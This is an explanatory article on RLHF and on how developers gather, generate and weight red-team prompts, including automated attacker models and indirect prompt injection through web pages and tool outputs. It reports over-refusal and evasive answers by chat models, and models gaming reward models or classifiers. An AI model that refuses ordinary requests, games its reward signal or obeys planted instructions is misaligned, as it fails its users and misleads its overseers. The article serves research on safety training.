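# Choosing red-team prompts and weighting safety against helpfulness in preference training

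## Preference training, and why safety and helpfulness can conflict

Preference training is a late stage in making a chat model, in which developers train a language model on judgements of which answers are better. It follows pretraining, where the model learns to continue text from a very large collection of documents, and usually a round of instruction tuning on example questions and answers. A model that has only been pretrained makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows such a model continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to write about the governor of Florida, an executive order and where 2009 falls in the Gregorian calendar. A model that has been through the later stages answers in two sentences and stops.

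Developers use preference training both to make a model's answers more useful and to stop it from giving answers that could hurt someone. The two aims are usually compatible, but they conflict on some requests, and a developer then has to decide which requests to train on and how much weight to give each aim.

### From judgements to a score

Preference training starts with a prompt and two or more answers to it. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same prompt in different ways. A person or another model reads the answers and picks the better one, and the developer stores the prompt with the chosen and rejected answers.

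Reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than people can supply while training runs. Developers therefore fit a reward model, which gives any answer to a prompt a numerical score. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. The standard recipe, which Lambert sets out in full, assumes that the probability of a judge preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

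$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the pairwise loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

If both answers have the same score, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores two points higher, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If the rejected answer scores two points higher, the loss is 2.13, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

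This loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding ten points to every score does not change it. Because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, the loss also does not determine how scores on different prompts compare, or what score makes an answer safe. This matters little when a developer is maximising a single score, but it matters more when they want to add two scores together or set a minimum for one of them.

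### Training against the score

In the reinforcement learning step, the chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the chat model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The reward model only approximates human judgement, so a chat model trained against it for long enough will learn to produce responses that the reward model scores too highly. Lambert's examples are long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and rare tokens that a model repeats because they raise the score. Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic measured this effect in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a chat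 model against the first while tracking its score on the second. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the first reward model gave higher scores than the second.

The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, which charges the chat model for moving away from its starting point:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r - \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the model it started as. To estimate the divergence, developers sample answers from π and average each answer's log-probability under π minus its log-probability under π₀. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows quickly when π assigns high probability to text that π₀ would almost never produce. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. Bai and colleagues set λ to 0.001 with divergences typically below 100, so the penalty rarely reached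 0.1 points, and they suspected it was unnecessary. Lambert nonetheless reports that most RLHF implementations use the penalty as of 2026.

Three training methods recur in this field.

- **PPO**, proximal policy optimization, compares the reward for an answer with the reward that a second network, the critic, expected, and makes better-than-expected answers more likely. As *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains, it also clips the ratio between new and old probabilities to a narrow band around 1, which removes the incentive for an excessively large update.
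- **GRPO**, group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the critic and instead judges each answer against a group of answers to the same prompt. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes its use in a released model, with PPO's clipping and a KL term inside the objective.
- **DPO**, direct preference optimization, trains the chat model on the stored pairs themselves, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives it by rewriting the KL-constrained objective so that the chat model's own probabilities, relative to its starting point, play the part of the reward.

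DPO is the simplest of the three to run, but it does not always perform best. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites studies in which PPO, with careful tuning and freshly sampled answers, matched or beat DPO on difficult alignment tasks.

### Prompts that test where refusal should stop

A developer's content policy is a written statement of what an answer may contain. A red-team prompt is one written, generated or selected because it is likely to draw an unsafe answer. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a second Anthropic paper, gives a mild example: "Can you help me hack into my neighbor's wifi?" A borderline prompt is harmless but resembles a harmful one. For example, a user might ask how to kill a Linux process, which only means stopping a running program.

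Over-refusal occurs when a model refuses a request it should have answered. Lambert quotes an early chat model's reply to that same Linux question, in which the model declined to help "harm or destroy Linux processes or any other living being". He attributes such replies partly to training and partly to the standing instructions that developers gave their deployed models, and he reports that such replies have become less common.

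The violation rate is the share of a model's answers that break the content policy on a given set of prompts. If six of a model's answers to 200 red-team prompts give real help with breaking into a network, its violation rate on that set is 3%. A model that refuses everything has a violation rate of zero, so the rate is of little use without a count of refusals on borderline prompts.

### One request, two judgements

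Suppose the model gives two answers to the wifi request. The first names an app that can do it. The second advises against it because breaking into a neighbour's network invades their privacy and may be illegal. The same labeller would pick the first answer if asked which is more helpful to the user, and the second if asked which is less harmful. If labellers are asked only which answer is better, they will disagree, because some will take "better" to mean more helpful and others will take it to mean less harmful.

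The pairwise loss allows only one winner per comparison. If half the labellers choose the first answer and half the second, the loss is lowest when the reward model scores the two equally, so reinforcement learning does not favour either. The labellers may have agreed on which answer was more helpful and which was more harmful, and disagreed only on how much weight to give each quality, but the data don't include that information. This is the argument for giving each answer separate helpfulness and safety scores. Meta later used two reward models to train its Llama 2 chat models, and the Safe RLHF method had annotators judge the two qualities separately.

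### Anthropic's first experiments

In 2022, Bai and colleagues collected separate data for helpfulness and safety. Their crowdworkers chatted with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and saw two possible answers at each turn. Some asked for help with text-based tasks and picked the more helpful and honest answer, while others tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what counted as helpful, honest or harmful. The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-team comparisons. Later rounds added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 red-team ones.

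The team then fitted reward models to mixtures of the two kinds of data, from all helpfulness to all red-team in steps of 10%, with 42,000 comparisons in each mixture. The models trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other. They would have scored around 50% if the two qualities were unrelated, so training them to prefer one quality had also led them to score the other lower. The red-team data consists of conversations that people steered towards harm, so this result applies to the requests where a clash is most likely, not to questions in general.

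Reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data performed reasonably well on both, and larger models did better. Raising the weight on the harmlessness loss tenfold reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest reward model, which had 13 million parameters, and by 1.5% in the largest.

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied the same dataset using 54 reward models from two families of small language models. One of their tests, XSTest, pairs a refusal with a real answer for each prompt, and some of the prompts are harmful while others are borderline. Reward models trained only on harmlessness data ranked the correct response first 98.7% of the time when the model should refuse, but 5.8% of the time when it should answer. A chat model trained to maximize such a score would learn to over-refuse.

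Tanwar and Atanasova's reward models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness often did worse than those trained for only one, and their scores were closer to zero even when they ranked a pair correctly. The mixed models roughly matched the helpful-only ones on several standard helpfulness tests, and did worst on adversarial tests that the helpful-only models also failed. Nearly half of the neurons associated with each quality were shared, and replacing these neurons' activations in the mixed model with those from the helpful-only or harmless-only model pushed it in opposite directions. It is unclear how far these findings apply to large models, because the 2022 experiments found that the conflict eased with size.

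### Evasive answers, and an attempted cure

Early in the 2022 project, many of Anthropic's chat models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness. Replying "I can't answer that" probably earns a very good score on a red-team prompt, and a model only has to recognise a harmful request to do it, whereas being helpful takes more learning. The scores were consistent with this explanation. On red-team prompts, the chat model's scores had reached the upper tail of those in the comparison data, while on helpfulness prompts they were still well inside the range.

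They also blamed the way they had collected the data. Red-teamers always continued with the more harmful answer, so conversations became more harmful, and beyond the first turn the dataset contained nothing to show what a good reply to a harmful request looks like. The researchers wanted a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the user out of it, which they nicknamed a "hostage negotiator". Training on a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. They recommended that others have workers pick the better answer in red-team conversations too. They had asked workers for the least harmful answer in early versions of their experiment, but some workers found this confusing while they were trying to provoke harm, and this often led to errors in the data. They planned to try this again with clearer instructions, so the paper does not show whether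 such data would fix the evasiveness.

*Constitutional AI*, published eight months later, replaced human judgements of harm with those of a model guided by 16 short written principles. In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered a red-team prompt, often harmfully. The researchers then had it criticise and rewrite its answer four times, each time using a randomly drawn principle. (The second answer to the wifi request above is a rewrite of this kind.) They did this for 182,831 red-team prompts, 42,496 written by people and the rest by a language model, and then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites and ordinary helpful answers.

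In the second stage, this model wrote a pair of answers to each red-team prompt, and a separate model picked the less harmful one according to a principle. The researchers combined these AI judgements with human judgements of helpfulness and trained a single reward model on both, so one score reflected both harmlessness and helpfulness.

Bai and colleagues report that the resulting chat model was "virtually never evasive", and crowdworkers found it less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than models trained only on human feedback. Bai and colleagues say that a change in the crowdworkers' instructions probably lowered the older helpful-and-harmless model's score, which favors the new model in the comparison. Crowdworkers in these tests were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, but the older model had learned from data collected without that instruction. With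 too much training, the new model became overly harsh or added stock reassurance ("you are valid, valued, and cared for") to most replies to red-team prompts. Helpfulness and harmlessness also still conflicted, as each rewrite raised the answers' scores on a reward model for harmlessness and lowered them on one for helpfulness.

### What the developer has to choose

Anyone who trains a chat model this way faces the same choices as Anthropic's researchers. The developer has to decide whether to get red-team prompts from crowdworkers or a language model, and which prompts to keep. The proportions of ordinary, red-team and borderline prompts can by themselves make a model more or less evasive, as the partial remedy of 2022 suggests. Scoring can use one overall judgement or separate judgements of safety and helpfulness, made by humans or by a model with written principles. If there are two scores,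 the developer needs a rule for combining them, such as a weighted sum, a threshold that the safety score must clear, or a limit on harm that holds while helpfulness rises. The training method partly determines where that rule is applied. PPO and GRPO can use a combined score as their reward, but standard DPO trains only on preference pairs, so the developer has to weigh safety against helpfulness to decide which response in each pair is preferred.

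## Where red-team prompts come from

Developers get red-team prompts by paying people to write them, by searching users' conversations, or by having a language model generate them. Each source leaves out some kinds of harm, so the model gets no training on them.

### People paid to provoke the model

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the red-team conversations for its first preference-training experiments. The company recruited 324 people in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. It asked them to get an AI assistant to say harmful things. The workers saw a short list of example topics but could pick their own. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. The workers saw two answers at every turn, which gave them twice as many chances to find a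 harmful one.

The workers made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes. Mechanical Turk paid them $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, so at those rates a dataset of this size costs roughly $58,000 to $74,000 in wages. Reviewing the conversations and looking after people who read disturbing text for a living cost extra. Anthropic put warnings in the instructions, encouraged workers to stay within their own tolerance for risky topics, and surveyed its reviewers about how the work made them feel.

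After each conversation, the worker rated its success from 0 to 4. The ratings clustered at the two ends, and workers reported success about 35% of the time. Three reviewers then read and rated each of 1,000 conversations. Agreement was weak, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure. A developer who keeps only the prompts rated successful in such a collection is relying on ratings that other workers might not reproduce.

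About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Paying workers by the task also encouraged shortcuts, and some wrote one insult template and kept swapping in new words. In the reviewed sample, the most common topics included discrimination, hate speech and violence, while self-harm, terrorism and child abuse were rarer. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to get malicious code, although the models had been trained partly on Python. Anthropic's staff found that the RLHF model would produce harmful text if they asked it to play a malicious character, but the dataset has no attacks of this type. Some workers asked about weapons or drugs, and the researchers could not tell whether they knew enough chemistry to judge the answers.

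### Crossing subjects with styles

Meta instructed the annotators for its Llama 2 chat models to write prompts that combined a risk category (the subject of the harm) with an attack style (the way of asking). For example, an annotator might write one prompt about fraud as a role play and another with deliberate misspellings.

A grid improves coverage because people choosing freely rarely produce unusual combinations. If workers choose a certain subject 2% of the time and, independently, a certain style 2% of the time, the combination turns up once in 2,500 prompts, or about 16 times in a collection the size of Anthropic's. A ten-by-ten grid with equal quotas would give about 390 examples in a collection of that size. These combinations matter because a model that refuses a plain request may still answer the same request in another style. A grid also lets a developer see which cells are empty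 before training starts.

The grid covers only the subjects and styles that its designers thought of. When Anthropic's reviewers sorted conversations into 20 topics, they often had to use the tag "Other". Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining a list of attack types with free exploration, so that workers can find attacks that the list omits.

### Searching conversations with a classifier

Developers can take red-team prompts from logs of real conversations instead of paying attackers to imagine what a hostile user would ask. Most of these conversations are harmless, so developers have to filter them. They usually use a moderation classifier, a model that scores text for categories of unsafe content such as hate speech or self-harm.

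In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, OpenAI's work on scoring answers against written rules, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) used such a classifier to curate about 6,700 safety-relevant conversations, each ending with a user message. The set includes requests the model should refuse and borderline ones it should answer, such as a request to classify a hateful passage. The researchers also ran the classifier over WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, and took 790 unsafe prompts for testing.

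This method needs very little human labour, but the automatic labels contain errors. When people labelled the same 6,700 conversations, they agreed with 96% of the labels for a gentle, sympathetic refusal and 90% of those for a firm one. But they thought the model should refuse 15% of the prompts that had been automatically labelled as fine to answer.

A classifier also introduces selection bias, because it mainly finds the kinds of harmful request it already recognises. Developers can correct label errors in the prompts they have collected, but the prompts the classifier misses never enter the dataset. Suppose users send 1,000 harmful requests, 800 in familiar forms and 200 in a form the classifier has never seen. If it flags 95% of the familiar requests and 10% of the others, the developer collects 760 familiar prompts and 20 unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar form is then less than 3% of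 the training data, despite being a fifth of the harmful traffic. If the developer uses the same classifier to pick test prompts, the measured violation rate can fall close to zero while unfamiliar requests still get harmful responses.

Moderation tools differ in what they flag. Mu and colleagues ran three of them on the same set of answers to the WildChat prompts, generated by a model with no safety training. The tools flagged 14%, 26% and 31% of the answers as unsafe. These figures are for answers, so they do not show how many harmful prompts a filter would miss. To find that out, people would have to read a random sample of the conversations the filter did not flag, which is slow when harmful requests are rare.

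A developer can also lower the score at which the classifier flags text. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) recommend this in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* to catch more failures, although it also produces more false alarms.

### Prompts written by a language model

Most later work on generated prompts builds on a paper by Perez and colleagues, who worked mainly at DeepMind. They used one language model to write questions, a second to answer them, and a classifier to flag offensive answers. Both language models were versions of Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters.

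In the simplest version, the researchers prompted the question-writing model for a list of questions to ask someone, and sampled half a million of them. Only 3.7% drew an offensive reply, but that was 18,444 failures without any person writing a question. Adjusting the instructions to target a new kind of harm usually took a few minutes. The researchers then tried to raise the success rate by showing the model examples of successful questions, fine-tuning it on them, and training it with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning worked best and drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of the resulting questions contained the word "invisible" because the model had converged on one kind of question that worked.

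The generated questions were also less often offensive than those of human attackers. In an older dataset of human attempts to provoke chatbots, 36% of the opening questions were offensive, compared with 2.3% of the questions from the simplest generator and at most 19% from generators trained by reinforcement learning. The language model was better at finding innocent-looking questions that led to offensive answers, so Perez and colleagues recommend using both human-written and generated questions.

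### Why an attacker repeats itself

An attacker that earns a reward only for success has no reason to vary its prompts. Let p(x) be the probability that it writes prompt x, and s(x) the chance that x works. Training maximises the average success:

$$\sum_x p(x)\, s(x) \;\le\; \max_x s(x)$$

The attacker gets the highest possible average score by writing its best prompt every time. Adding a second prompt that works almost as well would lower the average, even though a developer would learn more from having both.

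A KL penalty restrains this. With a penalty of weight λ and a starting distribution p₀, the best attacker is

$$p^*(x) \;\propto\; p_0(x)\, e^{\,s(x)/\lambda}$$

If two prompts are equally likely before training but succeed 90% and 80% of the time, training makes the first about 1.1 times as likely as the second when λ is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when λ is 0.01. Perez and colleagues got the "invisible" questions with the weakest of their three penalties. With the strongest, the questions were about as varied and difficult as those of human attackers.

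Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a better trade at OpenAI. They first generate a wide range of goals, then train an attacker to pursue whichever goal it receives. For unsafe answers, they took 5,000 prompts from Anthropic's red-team data and had a language model turn each into a goal and a yes-or-no test of whether an answer achieved it. The attacker makes several attempts at the same goal, and each new attempt earns more if it differs from the earlier ones:

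$$R_{\text{div}} = 1 - \max_{t<T}\, \text{sim}\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(p_t),\, \phi_{\text{style}}(p_T)\big)$$

Here φ is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's content, and sim measures how similar two embeddings are. The goals already vary, so the researchers wanted the diversity reward to encourage new ways of asking. They subtract the part of each embedding that reflects the goal, and the remainder, φ_style, mostly reflects how the attacker asks. They multiply the diversity reward by the reward for success, and they penalise long prompts because the attacker would otherwise pad them with arbitrary text to make them look different.

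They tested six attackers against GPT-4 Turbo. Higher diversity scores mean more varied prompts.

| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example in its instructions, no reinforcement learning | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Also penalised for resembling earlier batches | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Given goals, with a matching reward | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
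| Also rewarded for varying repeated attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Same, with variety measured on style alone | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The last attacker succeeded 17 points less often than the success-only attacker, but its prompts were far more varied. Results varied a lot between training runs, especially for the attacker penalised for resembling earlier batches.

The success rates come from OpenAI's moderation classifier, which also supplied part of the reward. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the attacks had achieved their assigned goals, the success rate fell to 15% for the attacker in the fourth row and 3% for those in the last two. The attackers had mostly learned to ignore the goal and draw out anything the classifier would flag. Generated prompts can therefore miss the same harms a classifier misses, just as filtered conversations do.

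### Searching the grid automatically

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, combined generation with a grid like Meta's. Their archive has ten risk categories and ten attack styles, and each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. The search repeats four steps:

1. The program draws a prompt from the archive at random and picks a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
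2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new category and then the new style. The program discards the result if it is too close to the original wording.
3. The target model answers the new prompt.
4. A judge model compares this answer with the one that the cell's current prompt drew. The new prompt takes the cell only if its answer is more unsafe.

The judge compares answers instead of scoring them because language models agree with people more often on comparisons. A fixed scale also has a maximum, and once a prompt reaches it, a better one can't score higher. Rewriting prompts across cells helps because a trick that works for one crime often works for another with small changes. Two simpler versions of the search did worse, one that wrote each prompt from scratch and one that only rewrote prompts within their own cells.

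After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archive worked against the small Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models, and 98% worked against two less guarded models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. When the researchers removed the check on wording in step 2, success against Llama 2 rose to 99%, but the prompts became much more alike. Their self-BLEU, a measure of shared wording, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. Many cells held minor edits of the same effective prompt, so a full grid does not guarantee variety.

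The search is also run against one particular model, and the prompts it finds may not work on others. Prompts found against Llama 2 worked on Mistral 64% of the time, but prompts found against Mistral worked on Llama 2 only 1% of the time. A developer who borrows an archive built against a weaker model may therefore get few useful prompts. Automatic judging can also overstate success. In a separate test on cyberattacks, an automatic evaluator counted every prompt as a success, while human experts counted 80% to 94%, depending on the target.

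### Training the attacker, defender and judge together

Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned the small Llama 2 model to refuse 1,200 of their prompts. The success rate of 300 held-out prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the search again on the new model, 39% of the resulting prompts worked. A fixed set of prompts goes out of date as soon as the model has learned from it, so there is reason to keep generating new ones during training. MART, an earlier method, alternates between attacking a model and training it on the results, and Beutel and colleagues recommend adding this alternation to any method of generating prompts.

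*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker, a defender and a judge in turn, all starting from the same Qwen3 model. The attacker rewrites a basic harmful request in a new style. It gets one reward for drawing unsafe answers from the defender and several other models, and another for keeping the meaning of the request. It gets a penalty when its prompts resemble its earlier successful ones. The defender loses a point for an unsafe answer, gets nothing for a bare refusal and gains a point for a safe answer that offers useful guidance. The judge learns to sort answers into these three kinds from the majority votes of several other models.

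To see what kept the attacks varied, the researchers removed parts of the system and measured diversity (higher is better). The full system scored 0.588. Without the diversity penalty it scored 0.514, and with the penalty but training only the attacker, it scored 0.156. With neither the penalty nor defender training, it scored 0.004, and the attacker kept producing the same templates. Training the defender alongside the attacker therefore increased variety more than the penalty did, probably because a repeated attack stops working once the defender has learned to resist it.

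The repetitive attacker had the highest success rate against a weak Nvidia model, 98.2% compared with 85.4% for the full system. Against a Llama 3.1 model, it almost always failed. Its success rate there is 0.2% in the paper's table and 2.8% in the text, both below the full system's 6.6%. Tan and colleagues describe the full system as highly successful against both models, which overstates its 6.6% success rate against Llama 3.1.

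Attack success against the largest defender, with 14 billion parameters, fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on a public set of harmful requests, and its reasoning scores barely changed. The researchers did not measure over-refusal. Larger judges were much more accurate. The largest labelled 98% of answers correctly by the end, but the 8-billion-parameter judge labelled only 64% correctly. The judge's mistakes feed into the training of both other models, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the loop could amplify them.

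People still have to supply the subjects of the prompts. TriPlay-RL started from 200 basic requests and nine rewriting techniques, and because the attacker must preserve the meaning of each request, it can find new styles but not new harms. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) takes its subjects from a database of documented AI incidents. A language model writes prompts based on those incidents, and a panel of small models is tested on them so that later rounds can focus on prompts that separate strong models from weak ones. *SSP-Bench* was built to test models rather than train them, but its results show why new prompts are useful. Google's Gemma 3 models scored within 1.1 points of each other on existing safety tests, where most models get nearly perfect scores. On the new prompts, the smallest model answered safely 93.8% of the time and the largest 85.5%.

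### Longer conversations and tools

Most generated prompts are single messages, although harm can build up over a conversation. Perez and colleagues generated whole dialogues and found that one offensive reply made further offensive replies more likely. Anthropic's crowdworkers held conversations of several turns, but Beutel and colleagues dropped the longer ones when they turned that data into goals. Their attacker makes repeated attempts, but each one starts a new conversation with the target.

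Models that browse the web or call other software read text their users did not write, and an attacker can plant instructions in it. This is called indirect prompt injection. Beutel and colleagues also generated these attacks, inserting the attacker's text into web pages and tool outputs. Most of the attacks had harmless goals, such as adding a link or replying in an odd style, because a model that obeys any planted text has failed its user.

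A general classifier cannot grade these attacks, because an answer containing a link may be what another user wanted. Each goal therefore has its own yes-or-no question for a grading model to answer. The researchers trained attackers on web pages and tested them on tool outputs with held-out goals. An attacker given only an example succeeded 2% of the time, while the trained attackers succeeded 32% to 42% of the time with almost no loss of overall diversity. Unlike the others, these attackers did not abandon their goals, because the goal's question was the only measure of their success.

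## Which prompts are kept, and in what proportion

Developers can collect far more red-team prompts than they need. In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) assembled more than 1.5 million harmful prompts, but the training mix they settled on uses 14,000 of them. Developers therefore have to decide which prompts to keep and how many ordinary prompts to train on alongside them. The proportion acts as a weight on safety, even if the developer never sets one explicitly.

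### Why solved prompts teach little

Reinforcement learning changes a model by comparing its answers. For each answer i in a group, GRPO computes the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where r_i is the answer's reward and std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose a model refuses a red-team prompt eight times out of eight and every refusal scores 1. Every reward equals the mean, so no answer has an advantage and the prompt teaches the model nothing. PPO gets to the same point more slowly, as its critic learns to expect a score of 1. Preference pairs have this problem too, because a labeller who sees two equally safe refusals has no safety judgement to record.

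If a model answers a prompt safely with probability p, the chance that n separate answers are all safe or all unsafe is

$$p^n + (1-p)^n$$

If the model passes a prompt with probability p, the chance that eight answers all pass or all fail is 0.8% when p is 50%, 43% when p is 90%, and 92% when p is 99%. The chance is the same if the pass and failure rates are swapped, so a prompt that the model fails 99% of the time is as wasteful as one it passes 99% of the time. The most useful prompts are those that the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

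Reward models give graded scores, so eight refusals to the same prompt rarely get exactly the same score. GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which can magnify tiny differences between refusals until they count as much as the difference between a refusal and a dangerous answer, so the model trains on noise.

The starting model matters for the same reason. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) began with Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-tuned model, partly because it gives both harmless and harmful answers to the same prompt. The team collected three to six answers per prompt, giving 3 to 15 pairs to compare.

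### Score thresholds in MART

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, started their rounds of attack and training with about 2,400 prompts that people had written to Llama 2's grid of subjects and styles, and used about 1,700 of them for training. The attacker and the target both began as the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Each round has six steps:

1. The attacker takes prompts that worked in the previous round and writes similar ones.
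2. The target answers each new prompt.
3. Two of Meta's reward models for Llama 2 score the answer from 0 to 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness.
4. If the safety score is below a threshold, the prompt counts as a successful attack and joins the attacker's training data.
5. If the safety score and the helpfulness score are both above their own thresholds, the answer joins the target's training data.
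6. The program drops everything else, and both models train on what it has kept.

One prompt in the paper asks what someone who wanted to skip paying taxes might ask an accountant. The target replied that this is illegal and listed questions about legal ways to pay less. The answer scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness, so it went into the training data. A short refusal to write a tweet that stereotyped a city's residents also scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so the program dropped it. The helpfulness threshold therefore excludes bare refusals.

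The attacker trains on the prompts that the target fails. The target learns only from its own good answers, so nobody has to write example answers to difficult prompts. A failed prompt can still help the target later, because the attacker writes variants of it and the target may answer some of those well.

This arrangement stalls if too few answers pass. In the first round, Ge and colleagues got more good answers by starting each prompt with a warning about unsafe requests. They dropped the warning in later rounds because it made the improved model too cautious. In the last round, they sampled several answers per prompt and kept one that passed.

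The table shows the violation rate after each round, counting any answer with a safety score below 0.5 as a violation.

| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the same collection | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's red-team prompts | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| The attacker's newest prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

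More than half of the improvement on both fixed sets came in the first round. The attacker's success rate rose slightly in round two and then fell. Ge and colleagues stopped after round four because only about a tenth of attacks were succeeding, too few to provide enough training data for another round.

The reward model that measured these rates had also selected the training answers. People who judged answers to the held-out prompts found that violations fell by just over half, from 17.2% to 8.0%, while the reward model measured an 85% drop. Before training, the reward model flagged nearly twice as many answers as people did, but afterwards it flagged fewer. The target had probably learned, in part, to give answers that the reward model wouldn't flag. On Anthropic's prompts, however, the reward model still flagged more answers than people did after training.

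Helpfulness scores on the team's own ordinary prompts fell by 3% to 4% between the first and fourth rounds, and scores on a public set of ordinary instructions barely changed. Neither set includes borderline prompts, so the model may have become more likely to refuse them without this appearing in either score.

Ge and colleagues also tried prompts that end in an optimised string of odd characters. These drew the most harmful answers in round one, but became much less effective once the target model had trained on them. That training did little to protect the model against attacks in ordinary language, so a prompt that works well as an attack can still be a poor training example.

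Stricter thresholds for the target's answers leave fewer but better examples. Of the values tested, a safety threshold of 0.8 and a helpfulness threshold of 0.4 gave the best results, though performance changed little across the range.

### Solved and unsolved prompts in Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues trained their model in three rounds and adjusted the prompt mix before each one. They divided the prompts into those unrelated to safety, safety prompts the model had solved, and safety prompts it had not. Most of the safety prompts came from public datasets, and the model solved the majority of them as training went on. From the second round, team members attacked the latest model by hand to find new safety prompts. They studied the successful attacks and added prompts that exposed weaknesses the public data had missed.

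The successful attacks were of four kinds. Some prompts asked the model to play a role, some asked for the advantages of something harmful, and some hid a harmful request among other instructions. In the fourth kind, the model refused but gave harmful details while explaining why. Dai and colleagues see these partial refusals as an intermediate stage as a model becomes both safer and more helpful. An untrained model would produce few of them, so a developer has to attack the current model to find them.

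Solved prompts stayed in the mix, which probably helped the model retain what it had learned. The paper does not define "solved", so another team could not repeat the sorting exactly.

Safe RLHF limits the average harm score over all the training prompts, so including too many prompts that the model already answers safely can let it meet the limit while still failing others. Suppose a safe answer scores −1, an unsafe one scores 5, and the limit is zero. If the model fails one prompt in ten, the average is −0.4, which is within the limit. Adding new prompts that the model fails raises the average.

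Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. The test set included a tenth of the red-team prompts from each round. Dai and colleagues credit the red-teaming with part of the improvement, but each round also brought new preference data and new reward models, so the experiment does not show how much the choice of prompts contributed.

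### The prompt mix as a hidden weight

Suppose a fraction ρ of the training prompts are red-team prompts and the rest are ordinary. The developer rewards answers to ordinary prompts with a helpfulness score h, and answers to red-team prompts with a safety score s. Training draws prompts at random from the mix, so the average reward for a model π is

$$J(\pi) = (1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}[h] + \rho\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{red-team}}[s]$$

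Dividing by 1 − ρ does not change which model scores best, and it shows the weight directly:

$$\frac{J(\pi)}{1-\rho} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}[h] + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{red-team}}[s]$$

The weight on safety is 0.11 when a tenth of the prompts are red-team prompts, 0.25 when a fifth are, and 1 when half are, so doubling the share from a tenth to a fifth more than doubles the weight.

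As an invented example, imagine that a general shift towards refusing raises the average safety score on red-team prompts by 0.30 and lowers the average helpfulness score on ordinary prompts by 0.05. The shift pays when

$$0.30\,\rho > 0.05\,(1-\rho), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \rho > \frac{0.05}{0.35} \approx 0.14$$

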